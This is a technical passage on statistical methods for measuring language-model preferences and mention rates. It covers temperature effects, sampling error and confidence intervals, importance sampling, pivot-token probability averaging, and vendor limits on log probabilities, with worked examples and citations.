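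Even when the software works as expected, a study may sample at one temperature and read log probabilities at another. A one-word answer with a probability of 60% in the unscaled distribution will make up 64% of replies sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and the difference comes entirely from the settings. To compare the two measures fairly, a researcher has to sample at a temperature of 1 or rescale the logits to match the sampling temperature.

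### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get a precise figure, although repeated replies to one prompt should be identical at that setting. Its two examples both involve true/false tests that a model answers with a single token.

Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly varies across questions and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the more likely of two answers, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. The average score is still one half, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

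That increase matters because sampling each question more often can't reduce the variance between questions. With one sampled answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. At temperature 1, two-thirds of it is sampling noise, which repeated answers would average out. At temperature 0, all of it comes from the choice of questions, so only adding questions would reduce it.

The second example adds bias. The probabilities are now spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 1/27. Three-quarters of them are above 1/2, so at a temperature of 0 the average score rises to 3/4. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, to 3/16. The researcher would report a score about 8 points higher than the model's score at its ordinary temperature.

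The same thing happens in a preference study that averages over many wordings of a question. If the cello has a 60% chance of being chosen under every wording, a model at temperature 0 will choose it every time, and a modest preference will look unanimous. Miller makes an exception for researchers who want to study the model at the new temperature, which is reasonable if people will use the model at that temperature. Otherwise he recommends using token probabilities when the answer is a single token and repeated sampling when it isn't.

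A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. They differed because of how the hardware grouped requests into batches. With software that stopped batching from affecting the output, all 1,000 completions were identical.

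*GYROval* presents models with 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and scores how often a model chooses the option that reflects a given cultural value. Didenko and colleagues put each scenario to 20 models 30 or 50 times at a temperature of 0. Repeated answers agreed 91.7% of the time for the least consistent model and 100% for six others. The typical model's thousands of answers provided as much statistical information as about 227 independent ones, roughly one per scenario, so repeating the scenarios added almost no information about the models' preferences.

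### Rankings survive better than rates

In a forced choice between two single-token answers, temperature can change the percentages a great deal, but it can't change their order. A pair with a larger $d$ has a larger $d/T$ at any temperature, so the option chosen more often at temperature 1 is also chosen more often at 0.5, and the most lopsided pair stays the most lopsided. Published tests of temperature mostly fit this pattern, although several report only statistics that temperature is least likely to change.

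Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and used the choices to fit a utility score for each outcome. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average utilities at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of samples per question than to temperature. But halving the temperature would roughly double the logit differences behind the choices, and a Pearson correlation stays the same if every utility doubles. The result is therefore good evidence that the relative positions of the outcomes were stable, but it provides little information about how often the models chose one outcome over another.

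Rankings also stayed stable when a model reasoned before choosing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice. The rank correlation between temperatures was at least 0.976. Only 8 of 150 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce at a 5% threshold. Changing the task around the question, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons for the same model.

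Didenko and colleagues ranked models instead of answers. They tested 11 of their models at temperature 0 and at the temperature each vendor recommends. The rank correlations between the two settings were 0.966 on one scale of cultural values and 0.989 on the other, and no model's score changed significantly. Small changes are still possible, since they estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take about 1,000 scenarios, over four times as many as they had.

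In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 imitate groups of people choosing between visual designs. Its choices differed significantly from real people's in 44% of 78 tasks at a temperature of 1 and in 41% at 0.2. Lowering top-p to 0.2 gave 38%, and neither change was significant. The spread of the simulated choices didn't narrow either, though it should have if each choice were a separate draw. This null result probably has a different explanation, because GPT-4.1 wrote the choices in batches of 20. It could plan a varied list and then assign a high probability to each item as it wrote it, much as Gu and colleagues' D-models did with digits. The result therefore doesn't carry over to a mention rate based on separate conversations.

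Rates and effect sizes are less stable. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked models which of two simulated patients should have priority, then measured how much the choice changed when they altered details linked to a hidden group. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the effect was 22.2 percentage points with one answer per prompt at temperature 0, and 16.3 with twenty answers per prompt at temperature 1. The number of samples also changed, but an average of twenty draws has the same expected value as one draw, so the difference is probably due to temperature or chance. Wu and Xiao's main conclusions held under both settings.

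Lowering the temperature can enlarge an effect or shrink it. If changing the details raises a patient's chance of selection from 45% to 55% at a temperature of 1, the 10-point effect grows to 100 points at a temperature of 0. If the chance rises from 70% to 90%, the 20-point effect disappears at 0, because the model selects that patient both times.

Averages can hide large changes in the answers to individual questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) put 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to versions of the small model Phi-3 at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0. At the low end, all or nearly all the answers to several questions were the same option. Yet between the lowest and highest temperatures, the average variance of the answers rose only from 0.068 to 0.078 for models told to play a demographic group, and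 from 0.104 to 0.112 for models fine-tuned on a group's writing. Higher temperatures brought the answers closer to those of real respondents but also produced many more invalid ones, so Williams and colleagues chose 0.9 as a compromise. Even then, the role-playing models gave only one distinct answer across 500 samples to between 6 and 17 of the questions, depending on the group.

Rankings based on averages can change too, even though the order within each question is fixed. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one model chooses the cello 60% of the time under every wording, while another chooses it 95% of the time under half the wordings and 35% under the rest. The second model has the higher average, 65%. At a temperature of 0, the first model's average rises to 100% and the second's falls to 50%.

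In Parikh's census of one-word answers, models' relative positions depended on temperature. He scored each model by how surprising its answers were given all the other models' answers, in bits, where each extra bit means an answer half as likely. At a requested temperature of 1, Phi-4 was the most unusual of the 105 models, with a score of 5.30 bits. When Parikh reran the census with each model's most likely tokens, Phi-4's score fell by about 2 bits, and most of the other unusual models also moved closer to the rest. Their first choices were fairly conventional, and much of their apparent originality came from sampling. Claude Fable 5, however, named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs at the higher temperature, so those unusual answers were stable defaults.

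## How many samples does a mention rate need?

A first-token log probability comes from one run of the model and has no sampling error. A mention rate comes from a limited number of replies, so two researchers with the same prompt and settings will usually get slightly different figures. If the replies are independent, the number that mention the target follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the estimated rate is then

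$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{M(1-M)}{n}}$$

where $M$ is the true mention rate and $n$ is the number of replies. For the cello's 27.6%, the error shrinks slowly as replies accumulate:

| Replies | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1 points | ±28 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | ±8.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | ±0.9 points |

Comparing two mention rates takes more replies than estimating one, because both rates have sampling error. If one model mentions the cello in 20% of replies and another in 30%, a study with 100 replies from each will detect the difference less than half the time at the usual 5% threshold. It needs about 290 from each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

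### Intervals for small counts

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is calculated from the observed rate because $M$ is unknown. This works poorly for small counts. If none of 100 replies mentions the cello, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the model could never mention it. With three mentions, the interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%.

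Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat{M} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{M}(1-\hat{M})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

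with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For 28 mentions in 100 replies, it runs from 20.1% to 37.5%. For three mentions it runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, and for none from 0 to 3.7%.

The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in this simulation from the same uniform distribution, which favours that interval. The assumption is reasonable for common instruments but doubtful for a rare one such as the theorbo, because it gives rates below 1% only a 1% chance.

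When no reply contains a mention, a one-sided upper bound is often enough. The bound is the rate $M$ at which a sample of $n$ replies would contain no mentions only 5% of the time, so $(1-M)^n = 0.05$. For 100 replies this gives 2.95%, and for larger samples it is close to $3/n$. A researcher who sees no mentions in 100 replies can therefore say that the rate is probably below about 3%, but not that it is zero.

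Ten replies provide little information about a single prompt. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate government actions from 1 to 5. They read the log probabilities of the five digits where they could, and otherwise drew ten answers at a temperature of 1. With ten answers, a digit's share can only be a multiple of 0.1. A digit with a true probability of 5% will be missing from 60% of such sets, and three appearances in ten are compatible with a true probability anywhere from 11% to 60%.

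Ten answers per scenario can still be enough for an average over many scenarios. Samway and colleagues used 144 scenarios, which makes 1,440 answers. If ratings of the same scenario typically vary by one point, the sampling error in the overall average is only about 0.03 points.

### Rare targets

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, so that both measures describe the same event. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of "theorbo" from one in a million to one in 10,000. The log probability rises by 4.6, from −13.8 to −9.2. But if a researcher samples 100 replies before fine-tuning and 100 after, there is a 99% chance that "theorbo" won't appear in either set. Even after fine-tuning, the researcher would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

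The rise could be an early sign of a larger change. If further training keeps multiplying the probability by ten, it will reach 10% after three more steps, and small samples would contain no theorbo answers until near the end. Rare answers can also matter when a model has many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands. If people ask the model the instrument question ten million times, the expected number of theorbo answers rises from 10 to 1,000.

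For any one user, though, the change is too small to notice, since 9,999 replies in 10,000 still name something else. The difference in log probability doesn't show this. A rise from 0.5% to 50% also adds 4.6, but it would change about half of the model's answers. Reporting the probabilities before and after, alongside the difference in logarithms, prevents the confusion.

The change may also have nothing to do with the theorbo. Fine-tuning can flatten the whole distribution, much as a higher temperature does. A temperature of 1.5 raises every probability to the power 2/3, so any word that started at one in a million rises to one in 10,000 before rescaling. A researcher can check for this by scoring the names of other rare instruments. If the log probability of "nyckelharpa" has also risen by about 4.6, the change isn't specific to the theorbo.

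A known probability $p$ also gives the chance of seeing the target at least once in $n$ independent replies:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) use this formula to calculate how many attempts it would take to make a model reproduce a passage from its training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens of the passage and multiply the probabilities of the next 50. In one example the product is 16.2%, so a match would take about six attempts on average, and 14 attempts would give at least a 90% chance of a match.

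To check the formula, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia texts with Pythia 6.9B, an open-weight model. The observed frequency of at least one match agreed with the calculated probability. Probability theory guarantees this if the draws are independent and $p$ is correct, so the test mainly confirms that they calculated $p$ correctly.

Their results also show how much a single reply at temperature 0 can miss. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the training data when the software always took the most likely token, and 9.04% with random sampling and enough attempts. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B at temperature 0, but fewer under random sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

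Hayes and colleagues calculate the probability that a model produces an exact string immediately after a fixed text. For the cello, the equivalent is the 4% chance that a reply opens with "Cello", which gives a 98% chance of at least one such opening in 100 replies. The chance that at least one reply mentions the cello anywhere depends on the 27.6% mention rate, and reaches 96% after only ten replies. With enough attempts, the chance of at least one mention approaches 100% for any word the model can produce, so a report that a model "has named the theorbo" means little without the number of attempts.

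### Importance sampling

Counting mentions discards information that the model has already computed. At every step of a reply, the model gives a probability that the target comes next, but the count records only whether the software drew it. Importance sampling, which Boyd and colleagues use for questions about future events in a sequence, makes use of those probabilities. For a target that is a single token, the method can estimate a mention rate as follows:

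1. Generate a reply with the target forbidden, by setting its probability to zero at each step and rescaling the rest.
2. Record $p_k$, the probability that the target would have had at step $k$.
3. Multiply the values of $1 - p_k$ for the whole reply.
4. Average these products over many replies and subtract the average from 1.

In symbols, with $q$ for the distribution of replies in which the target is forbidden,

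$$M = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\prod_k (1 - p_k)\right]$$

The product corrects for the software forcing the model to avoid the word. Suppose that in one such reply "cello" had a probability of 0.04 at the first token, 0.20 at the sixth and practically zero elsewhere. The product is 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.768, so this reply contributes an estimate of 0.232 instead of a count's 0 or 1. If a rare word has a probability of one in a million at each of ten steps, a single reply gives an estimate of about one in 100,000. Counting would take 100,000 replies on average to find one mention. The estimate can't have a higher variance than a count from the same number of replies, because every product lies between 0 and 1.

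Boyd and colleagues used importance sampling with GPT-2 to estimate a related quantity, the number of tokens until a sentence ends. For four openings, including "In my opinion", the variance was about a sixth of that from ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. Ordinary sampling would need about six times as many samples to match this, and the standard error was about 2.4 times smaller. The end of a sentence is a common event, so the reduction could be different for a rare word. In their tests on smaller models, ordinary sampling typically gave an estimate of exactly 0, and the advantage of importance sampling shrank as they looked further ahead.

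The method needs the target's probability at every step, which companies with closed models seldom provide. A target that spans several tokens takes more work, because the software has to block "ello" after " c" but allow it elsewhere. Importance sampling can also fail when the mention depends on a rare opening. Suppose the model names the theorbo only in replies that begin by discussing Baroque music, and one reply in 10,000 begins that way. A sample of 100 replies will almost certainly include none of them, so every recorded $p_k$ will be close to zero and the estimate will be much too low, without any sign of a problem.

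### Many wordings or many replies

More replies to one prompt give a more precise mention rate for that prompt. A researcher who wants to know how often the model favours the cello in general also has to allow for other ways of asking. Miller splits the variance of an average score into variation between questions and variation between answers to the same question. Applied to $N$ wordings with $K$ replies each, the formula is

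$$\text{Var}(\hat{M}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the mention rate under a given wording and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single reply, scored 1 for a mention and 0 otherwise. The formula treats the wordings as a random sample of the ways someone might ask, which is optimistic if one person wrote them all.

In Miller's example of evenly spread probabilities, two-thirds of the variance comes from sampling when each question gets one answer. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Reading exact token probabilities removes all of the sampling variance but leaves the variation between questions. It works only if the model's first token is its answer.

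Suppose the cello's mention rate averages 27.6% over all wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings, and the researcher can collect 1,000 replies in total. The last column shows what the standard error would be if the exact rate for each wording were known.

| Wordings | Replies to each | Standard error | With exact rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 points | 15.0 points |
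| 10 | 100 | 4.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |

With a single wording, collecting 1,000 replies or using an exact probability doesn't help much. A researcher who treats all 1,000 replies as independent would still report a standard error of about 1.4 points in every row. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way. He found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

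Wording can matter more than sampling. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models. They ran one version of the instructions ten times to measure sampling noise, and used 30 versions to measure the effect of wording. The 30 versions described the respondent in different words and had a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The sum of the two standard deviations was larger than the spread between models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

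Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, so it gave the same answer each time they repeated one version. Across versions, however, its answers to a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale, and repeating a single version would not have shown this variation.

The count of 49 probably overstates the problem. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding standard deviations gives a larger total than independent sources of noise would produce. They also ran the open-weight models at temperature 0 when they varied the wording, which can exaggerate small shifts. A combative tone may also change how the model interprets the question, in which case a different answer isn't noise.

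A few wordings are enough to reveal a large effect of wording but not to measure it precisely. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) finds that three phrasings of a scoring instruction give only an imprecise estimate of the variation between phrasings. If the effects of wording are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three wordings, and from 0.8 to 1.3 times with 30.

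Using too few replies per wording can lead to the opposite mistake. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that ignoring sampling noise can inflate the apparent effect of prompts. If the cello's true rate were 27.6% under every wording, the rates measured from ten replies to each would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points. To find the real variation between wordings, a researcher has to subtract the expected sampling variance, $\sigma^2/K$, from the observed variance.

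Repeated samples of each wording matter more when a study compares two models on the same wordings, because a wording that raises the mention rate equally for both models doesn't change the difference between them. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) studied such comparisons on tests with right answers and found that sampling noise usually exceeded the variation between questions that remained in the difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant when Wang used one answer per problem and ignored the fact that both models had answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowered this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

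A before-and-after study of fine-tuning could benefit in the same way, which would justify sampling more replies per wording. But although the same programming problems tend to be hard for different models, the wording of a preference question may not affect those models similarly.

### Rare on one prompt or rare across many

A model with an overall mention rate of one in 10,000 might name the theorbo once in 10,000 replies under every wording, or it might name it every time under one wording in 10,000 and never under the others. The log probability at an ordinary prompt would be about −9.2 in the first case and far lower in the second. No amount of sampling from that prompt would reveal the unusual wording.

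Research on low-probability estimation often concerns outputs that only a small share of inputs produce. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models at temperature 0, where each input either produces the target token or doesn't. It estimates the share of randomly generated inputs that produce the target. The targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running over four billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

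The most accurate methods in their tests used importance sampling over inputs. They searched for inputs that made the target more likely, then reweighted the results to match the original distribution. The search must still find at least one input that produces the target. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest targets it often finds none, so the estimate is zero. They instead sample from the model's internal activations, which avoids many of these zeros but depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations. Which method scored better depended on whether their scoring penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

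Jones and colleagues deal with both kinds of rarity together. Each query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of producing a given behaviour, and the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces it is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This is the same formula as for repeated replies, except that the probability can differ between queries. The total can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

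They measured $p_i$ in three ways that resemble the measures of a stated preference. For a query about making chlorine gas, they calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, and the probability of the keyword "bleach" after the earlier words of that sentence. They also sampled replies and counted those containing the keyword. Calculating the probability of the exact sentence takes only one run of the model but misses every other way to give the same instructions. The keyword probability is relevant only if the user can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling comes closest to measuring the event of interest. For 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, it took at least 100 replies per query.

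Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities to sets of queries too large to test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their tests on misuse. The method assumes that the larger set comes from the same distribution as the smaller one, so its forecasts wouldn't account for a new kind of question that makes the behaviour common.

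## Can the two measures be combined when the answer comes late?

A researcher can combine the two measures by sampling the text before the answer, reading the target's probability where the answer begins, and averaging those probabilities over many replies. A first-token log probability is exact, but it is measured too early if the model opens with "I would probably choose the". Counting sampled answers accounts for that opening text but records only a yes or a no for each reply.

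Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, call that point the pivot token: the first generated token that settles which of a fixed set of options the model has chosen. In "I would choose the cello because", it is "cello". The position of the pivot varies between replies, so the researcher has to find it in each one:

1. Sample $n$ replies at a temperature of 1 and store the log probabilities at every step.
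2. Find the pivot token in each reply.
3. At that position, divide the target's probability by the total probability of all the options.
4. Average the results.

With $G_i$ for the text before the pivot in reply $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{P(\text{target} \mid G_i)}{\sum_j P(j \mid G_i)}$$

Suppose five sampled replies about a favourite instrument reach their answers like this:

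| Text before the answer | Probability of "cello" among the options |
|---|---|
| "I love low, warm sounds, so I'd pick the" | 0.9 |
| "For sheer range, nothing beats the" | 0.1 |
| "I don't play anything, but I like the" | 0.2 |
| "The closest thing to a human voice is the" | 0.7 |
| "My favourite would have to be the" | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.40 |

The estimate is 40%. None of these replies opens with "Cello", so a first-token reading would miss all of them. An answer prefix would select one row of the table in advance, and the result could range from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on the row.

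Dividing by the option total is safer here than at the first token. Suppose that after "I'd pick", the model gives "cello" a probability of 0.06, "piano" 0.04 and "the" 0.90, and that "the" leads to either instrument with equal probability. The cello's true share is 0.06 + 0.45 = 51%. In one reply in ten, the pivot comes straight after "I'd pick", where the cello's renormalised value is 0.6. In the other nine, the value is 0.5, so the average is also 51%. Without the division, the average would be 45.6%. A position with a small option total rarely becomes the pivot, and dividing by that total exactly offsets how rarely it does.

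### Same mean, no greater variance

Let $A$ be 1 if a reply's answer is the target and 0 otherwise. Given the text $G$ before the pivot, and given that an option comes next, the software draws the target with probability $b$. So $\mathbb{E}[A \mid G] = b$, and averaging over all the texts that could come first gives

$$\mathbb{E}[b] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[A \mid G]\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]$$

The average probability and the share of counted answers therefore estimate the same quantity. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single counted answer in two:

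$$\text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid G]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(A \mid G)\big] = \text{Var}(b) + \mathbb{E}[b(1-b)]$$

The first term comes from differences in what the model writes before its answer. The second is the noise from drawing the answer itself, and it can't be negative, so $\text{Var}(b) \le \text{Var}(A)$. With $n$ independent replies, both variances shrink by a factor of $n$ and the inequality still holds. (Miller's split between questions and repeated answers is the same law applied to different sources of variation.)

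If the five texts in the table were equally likely and the only ones possible, the variance of a counted answer would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Of that, 0.112 would come from differences in the probabilities between texts and 0.128 from noise in the final draw. With 100 replies, the standard error would be 4.9 percentage points for counting and 3.3 for the combined method.

Sun and Zhang prove both results and extend them to quantities calculated from the shares, such as sensitivity to price. If the quantity is a smooth function of the shares, both methods converge on the same value, and the combined method has no greater variance in large samples.

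### How much it saves

Sun and Zhang tested the method by asking GPT-4o to choose between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while Pampers were offered at 16 prices from 25 to 40 cents. They ran each prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. The most common opening was "I would choose", followed by a brand name in bold. The pivot came at about the sixth token on average, with a standard deviation of nearly five tokens.

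Over 1,000 replies per price, the two methods gave almost identical market shares, as the proof implies, but they converged at different speeds. To measure this, Sun and Zhang fitted a standard model of consumer choice and estimated how strongly price affected the language model's decisions. They treated the estimate from all the counted answers as the true value, then checked how many runs per price each method needed for a 95% chance of coming close to it.

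| Target accuracy | Counted answers | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 93 runs | 5 runs |
| Within 5% | 383 runs | 16 runs |

With only one run per price, the combined method gave an average price coefficient of −0.468, close to the true −0.463. Counting gave an average of −8.754, because a single answer per price often makes the switch from one brand to the other look abrupt. With 100 runs per price, both methods averaged close to the true figure, but the combined estimates varied less between repeated samples, with a standard deviation of 0.005 compared with 0.022 for counting. The combined method also better predicted the model's choices at three held-out prices when there were one to three runs, but counting did very slightly better with 100.

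The saving of roughly twentyfold depends on what GPT-4o wrote before naming a brand. "I would choose" gives little indication of which brand will follow, so the probability at the pivot hardly varied between replies to the same prompt. The saving is smaller if the earlier text favours one answer. The table compares Sun and Zhang's average variances with those for the five cello texts and for an invented case in which reasoning has almost settled the answer. In the invented case, the cello's probability at the pivot is either 0.98 or 0.02, again with a mean of 0.40.

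| | Variance of a counted answer | Variance of the probability | Counted replies needed per combined reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nappy brands | 0.111 | 0.0046 | 24 |
| Five cello texts | 0.240 | 0.112 | 2.1 |
| Settled reasoning | 0.240 | 0.220 | 1.1 |

The combined method removes only the noise from sampling the final answer, and little of that noise remains once the reasoning has settled on an answer. This is probably the usual case with a reasoning model that compares several instruments at length before it replies. The researcher still needs many separate reasoning traces, because a log probability read after only one trace depends on chance as much as a single sampled answer does.

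### Where it goes wrong

The proof assumes that the pivot can be identified as soon as it appears. Suppose a model is equally likely to name the cello or the oboe first, and half the replies that name the cello first continue with "comes close, but I'd pick the oboe". The cello's true share is then 25%. A researcher who reads each reply to the end, marks the token that decided the answer, and averages the cello's probability at the marked tokens will get 37.5%. In three-quarters of replies the marked token is the first instrument, where the cello's probability is 0.5, and in the rest it is the final "oboe", where the cello's probability is 0. Marking the first instrument in every reply would give 50%, which is even less accurate. Counting final answers is safer when a model often changes its answer partway through a reply.

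Several mentions cause a different problem, because the combined method estimates how often the model chooses the cello, not how often it mentions the word. The importance-sampling method described earlier suits a mention rate better. Replies that never choose anything have no pivot. Counting them as zero gives the cello's share of all replies, while leaving them out gives its share of actual choices.

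When options begin with the same token, the pivot comes later. If "cello" and "clarinet" both start with " c", the next token determines which one is chosen, and a reply containing "piano" instead contributes zero to the mean for "cello". The mean is still correct, but the method removes less noise.

The sampled text and the probabilities must use the same temperature. Suppose the model has two possible openings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its probability of choosing the cello over the piano is 0.2 after the first and 0.8 after the second.

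| | Cello's share |
|---|---|
| Sampling at $T = 1$, either method | 38% |
| Sampling at $T = 0.5$, unscaled log probabilities | 29% |
| Sampling at $T = 0.5$, counted answers | 20% |

The middle figure mixes the two settings. Rescaling the logits at the pivot to $T = 0.5$ would lower it to 20%, in agreement with the counts. Sun and Zhang warn that their result holds only at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. When they varied the temperature with Pampers at 31 cents, the counts overstated the leading brand at temperatures below 1, while the average probability stayed near its value at temperature 1. Above 1, both measures moved towards an even split, but the counts moved further.

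Sun and Zhang also expect difficulties with reasoning models. The company may hide the reasoning, and the model may discuss several options before it commits to one. If the reasoning contains "so I'll say the cello", the pivot is there, and "Cello" in the visible reply only repeats the choice. Asking for the decision first makes the pivot easy to find, but the model can then skip reasoning that would have changed its choice.

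### Does reasoning first change the answer?

The combined method estimates how often a model gives each answer after writing something first, which can differ from how often it would give that answer if it had to answer at once. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, compared the two for models that predict how shoppers will behave. They tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, and four versions of it fine-tuned on consumer data. The four tasks covered responses to coupons, vouchers and the removal of products from shops.

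In the direct condition, the model had to answer "YES" or "NO", and the researchers measured the probability of "YES" at the first token, renormalised over the two answers. In the other condition, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice. The researchers then added the same yes-or-no instruction and measured the probability of "YES" in the same way. Both conditions used the same model weights and the same facts about the customer.

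They scored each method by how well it ranked real customers, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen customer who acted gets a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing gives 50 points out of 100. The direct reading ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons. In the comparisons it won among open-weight models with both scores available, it led by 1.5 to 14.5 points. The exception was the untuned model on grocery coupons, which scored 2.2 points higher after writing a rationale. On two other tasks, that model also did better with the direct reading.

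In one of the 12, GPT-5.5 gave no log probabilities, so Kraisingkorn and colleagues compared a number the model wrote before any prose with one it wrote after, and the first did 1.4 points better. In another, on product removals, one model predicted the same category for all 380 customers after writing its rationale, while the direct reading of the same model scored 76.6. The 13 comparisons share models and customers, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent tests would.

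Sampling noise explains only part of the gap. Averaging over three sampled answers recovered 28% of it, which suggests that the rationales systematically changed the predictions. When the version trained to write rationales answered directly on the grocery coupons, its probabilities closely followed each customer's past redemption rate, with a rank correlation of 0.72. After a rationale, the correlation was 0.31, and only 17% of the rationales mentioned that rate. Its answers were also mostly settled by then, with 87% of the probabilities below 0.02 or above 0.98, so averaging probabilities instead of counting answers would have gained little.

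A better ranking didn't always come with a more accurate rate. For one fine-tuned model on the coupon task, the direct probabilities averaged 76%, although only 20% of customers redeemed a coupon. After a rationale, the average was 21%, though the ranking was slightly worse. A researcher who wants to know how often a model names the cello needs an accurate rate, so the 12 wins for direct reading aren't a reason to prefer it.

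Like the survey simulations of Ahnert and colleagues, this study tests predictions about other people, not the model's own stated preference. Reasoning could make a model worse at predicting shoppers without misrepresenting which instrument the model favours. All three researchers work for Amity Group, which has developed customer-simulating models of this kind. Two of the four tasks use public data, so others can check those results.

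### What companies let researchers read

The combined method needs log probabilities at the pivot, a known temperature and, for a reasoning model, the text of the reasoning. Companies used to provide the first two more widely. Google's July 2025 guide to log probabilities, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its example. In an August 2026 thread on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt asked why newer models didn't return log probabilities. J_Kvt was told that the Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intentional.

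Some of those models also ignore the temperature. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports in a blog post that Google's migration guide lists two such models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which also ignore top-p and top-k. Requests with these settings can still succeed, so researchers could report a temperature that had no effect.

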